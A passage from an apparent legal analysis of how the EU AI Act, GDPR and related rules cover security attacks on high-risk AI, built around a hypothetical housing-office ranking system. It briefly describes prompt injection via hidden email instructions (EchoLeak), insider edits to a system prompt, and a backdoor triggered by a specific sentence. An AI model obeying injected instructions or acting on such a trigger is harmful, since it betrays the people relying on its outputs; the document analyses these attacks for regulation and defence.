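| The Act's requirements for high-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

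Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026. It has little to apply to yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect at the same time as the postponed duties.

The last row matters most for the housing office. If it bought its system in November 2027, it could run the system unchanged until August 2030 without meeting the Act's security requirements, though the GDPR would apply throughout. Other offices could buy more copies of the same model after the deadline. Retraining the system each year on newly closed files might end this grace period, but the Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant change in design.

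CEN and CENELEC sent prEN 18282 to their national members for comment in May 2026. Publication is forecast for 12 January 2027. Companies that follow the final standard will be presumed to comply with the parts of Article 15 it covers, but only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If the standard is published on time, companies would have almost 11 months to apply it before December 2027.

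### Whether "third parties" includes insiders

An official who edits the housing office's system prompt is not a third party in the ordinary sense. The first part of Article 15(5), read literally, would therefore not cover the insiders at xAI and ByteDance, even if their systems had been high-risk. The draft standard also uses the phrase "third parties". *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* defines cybersecurity as protection against "external actors" but then gives disgruntled employees as its first example.

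"Third party" could be read more broadly. The AI Act doesn't define it, but the GDPR's definition leaves out only those employees who are authorised to process the data. The EDPB's guidance therefore treats an employee who obtains data without authority, for their own purposes, as a third party. A court could apply the same reasoning to someone who alters a system without authority. That reasoning would work less well for an official whose job includes editing the prompt and who misuses that permission.

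The rest of Article 15(5) helps more because neither the requirement of appropriate security nor the list of attacks depends on who the attacker is. A poisoned case file does the same damage whoever wrote it. Article 9 also requires providers to evaluate risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which should include misuse by staff. However, it explicitly requires them to adopt measures only for risks that arise when people use the system as intended.

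The GDPR fills most of the remaining gap. Article 32 requires controllers and their suppliers to ensure that staff process personal data only on instructions, and *I v. Finland* concerned this kind of danger. Article 32 applies to the housing office because every application contains personal data. It would not help with an insider who changed a high-risk system that handles no personal data, such as one controlling a water supply.

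A bigger difficulty may be that Article 15 regulates how the provider builds the system, while the official works for the deployer. The provider can supply version history and require two people to approve each prompt, but the deployer still chooses those two people.

### AI agents and office assistants

The five threats named in Article 15(5) come from an earlier generation of AI, but the list is open and probably also covers prompt injection. In EchoLeak, an attacker plainly altered Copilot's outputs through instructions hidden in an email. A provider could argue that a model that follows instructions has not made a "mistake", the word the article uses for adversarial examples, but that argument is unlikely to succeed. The draft standard also defines direct and indirect prompt injection and has a separate clause on generative models.

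Agents cause a deeper problem because the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do as well as on how the model reacts. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and clearly divided roles. An office can quickly change an agent's risks by connecting it to a mailbox. Some failures also begin without an attack. Together AI's coding agent, for example, published a credential by mistake. In a high-risk system, such a mistake would fall under Article 15(4), the Act's separate rule on errors and faults.

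The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that defines which technologies an outside certification body may assess. The list would rarely affect a benefits system, because providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk. If an ordinary assistant is not high-risk, its provider has no duty under Article 15, even when the assistant has access to thousands of emails about illness and debt.

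Two other laws provide some of the same protection. The GDPR requires organisations, including suppliers such as Microsoft that process personal data for customers, to keep that data secure. This matters in cases like EchoLeak, which customers could not have prevented themselves. The Cyber Resilience Act will impose duties on manufacturers of commercial software, but it probably would not cover Lilli, because McKinsey built the assistant for its own staff.

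Extending Article 15 to every assistant would force many small companies to prepare risk files for tools that summarise meetings, so leaving data extraction to the GDPR seems reasonable. Output manipulation is less well covered. If someone rewrote Lilli's prompts so that consultants gave bad advice about a factory closure, the workers who lost their jobs might have no claim under any of these laws, because the attack need not involve their data.

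### Who decides that a risk to a right is acceptable

Article 9(5) requires that the remaining risk be judged acceptable but doesn't specify by whom. In practice, the provider will usually decide, guided by a standard. Engineers can measure how often an attack succeeds, but they can't determine by measurement alone whether one success in a thousand is acceptable when a family may lose its home.

*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes to answer it with principles that courts and safety regulators already use. One is proportionality. Another is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means adding protection until its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. In symbols, a provider may refuse a measure only if

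*c > k · Δp · (L + H)*

where *c* is the cost, *Δp* the reduction in the probability of harm, *L* the owner's loss and *H* everyone else's. The factor *k* is greater than 1 and expresses how large the disproportion must be.

The result depends heavily on whose losses *H* includes. In the earlier hypothetical example, a measure costing €50,000 a year saved the housing office an average of €20,000 and everyone combined €500,000. If only the office's loss counts, it may refuse the measure whenever *k* is below 2.5, but it can never refuse if everyone's loss counts.

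The draft standard is ambiguous here. Its introduction says that attacks can harm fundamental rights, but its definition of cybersecurity risk has a note, taken from an older security standard, that describes threats that "cause harm to an organization". A provider that followed the note would leave out *H*.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Article 9 requires tests against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. An overall accuracy threshold of 89% would not catch the backdoor described earlier, which was triggered by an advice centre's sentence and made the system reject every applicant it targeted.

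Defenders of the standard can reply that it was never meant to settle such questions. CEN-CENELEC state that it does not replace the protection of fundamental rights, and VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a companion standard, EN 18228, that covers risks to rights. Courts also accept some risk, as the Bulgarian tax ruling shows, and a presumption of compliance can be challenged.

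The ENISA report *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023) warned that separate groups might handle cybersecurity and trustworthiness, although each depends on the other. Human oversight, for instance, can reveal that an attack has changed a system's behaviour. The software company's security team should therefore receive its limits from people who have assessed the effect on applicants, rather than set them alone.

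### The housing office under the Act

The benefit-ranking system is probably high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The model assesses each applicant's circumstances, and a four-month wait can cause someone to lose their home. Both points weigh against an objection the software company might raise, that a priority score affects when people get an answer, not whether they qualify, and that Annex III mentions priority only for emergency services. The Act's exception for minor preparatory tasks would not help the company, because it never applies to systems that profile people.

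Suppose the high-risk rules already apply and two separate incidents occur. In the first, an outsider uses a stolen password to copy the retrieval store. In the second, an official secretly adds a sentence to the system prompt that lowers the scores of families with a disabled child.

| | Stolen records | Altered rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Housing office | Notifies the data protection authority and informs the software company if the theft may be a serious incident | Informs the software company and the market surveillance authority immediately, and keeps the logs |
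| Software company | Helps to investigate, and reports the theft if it counts as a serious incident | Reports the incident within 15 days and investigates without destroying evidence |
| Rights bodies | Learn of it from the market surveillance authority if it is a serious incident involving rights | Learn of it from the market surveillance authority |
| Applicants | Must hear from the office if the risk to them is likely to be high | Have no right under Article 73 to be told |

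The theft falls mainly under the GDPR. It counts as a serious incident under the AI Act only if it led to an infringement of fundamental rights law, which the theft alone does not prove. The woman whose address was in the store can complain to the data protection authority and claim compensation.

The AI Act does more in the case of the altered rankings. Until the software company has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule could preserve the edited prompt that a family would need as evidence.

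The reporting duty still depends on finding an infringement of EU law. If the official had targeted an ethnic group, the EU's race equality directive would apply, since it covers social protection and housing. EU legislation on disability discrimination mainly covers employment, so the report would have to rely on the GDPR's fair processing requirement or the Charter itself.

Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that deployers have to inform people when they use a high-risk system in decisions about them, so the families would at least know that one was involved. A family could complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, and could ask the office under Article 86 to explain the system's role in a decision that seriously affected them. The office might answer that a place in a queue is not a decision. But the Court of Justice interpreted that word broadly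 in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a credit score can itself be a decision under the GDPR if a lender relies on it heavily.

An explanation of one score may still look plausible. An equality body is better able to find the pattern because it can ask for information on how the system treats whole groups. Since the Omnibus, it makes requests under the AI Act through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. The equality body can still question the office directly where other laws give it that power.

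### A human rights treaty and an American framework

The Council of Europe, the organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. The convention focuses on the people affected, requiring countries that join to provide effective remedies for human rights violations involving AI and to ensure that people can get enough information to contest decisions. It is much vaguer than the AI Act on security, mentioning "adequate quality and security" as something that national rules could include. It names no attacks and does not limit protection to attacks by third parties. It covers public authorities fully but gives countries more choice about how to address risks from private companies.

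In December 2025, the US standards institute NIST published a draft cybersecurity profile for AI, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI systems. The framework is voluntary and helps an organisation manage threats to its own objectives. It covers insider threats more easily than Article 15(5) does, because it includes monitoring what staff do as well as what outsiders attempt.

Its weakness is that the organisation chooses the objectives. A housing office would give high priority to protecting its system prompt if fair treatment were among its objectives, but might give it low priority if it looked only at its budget.
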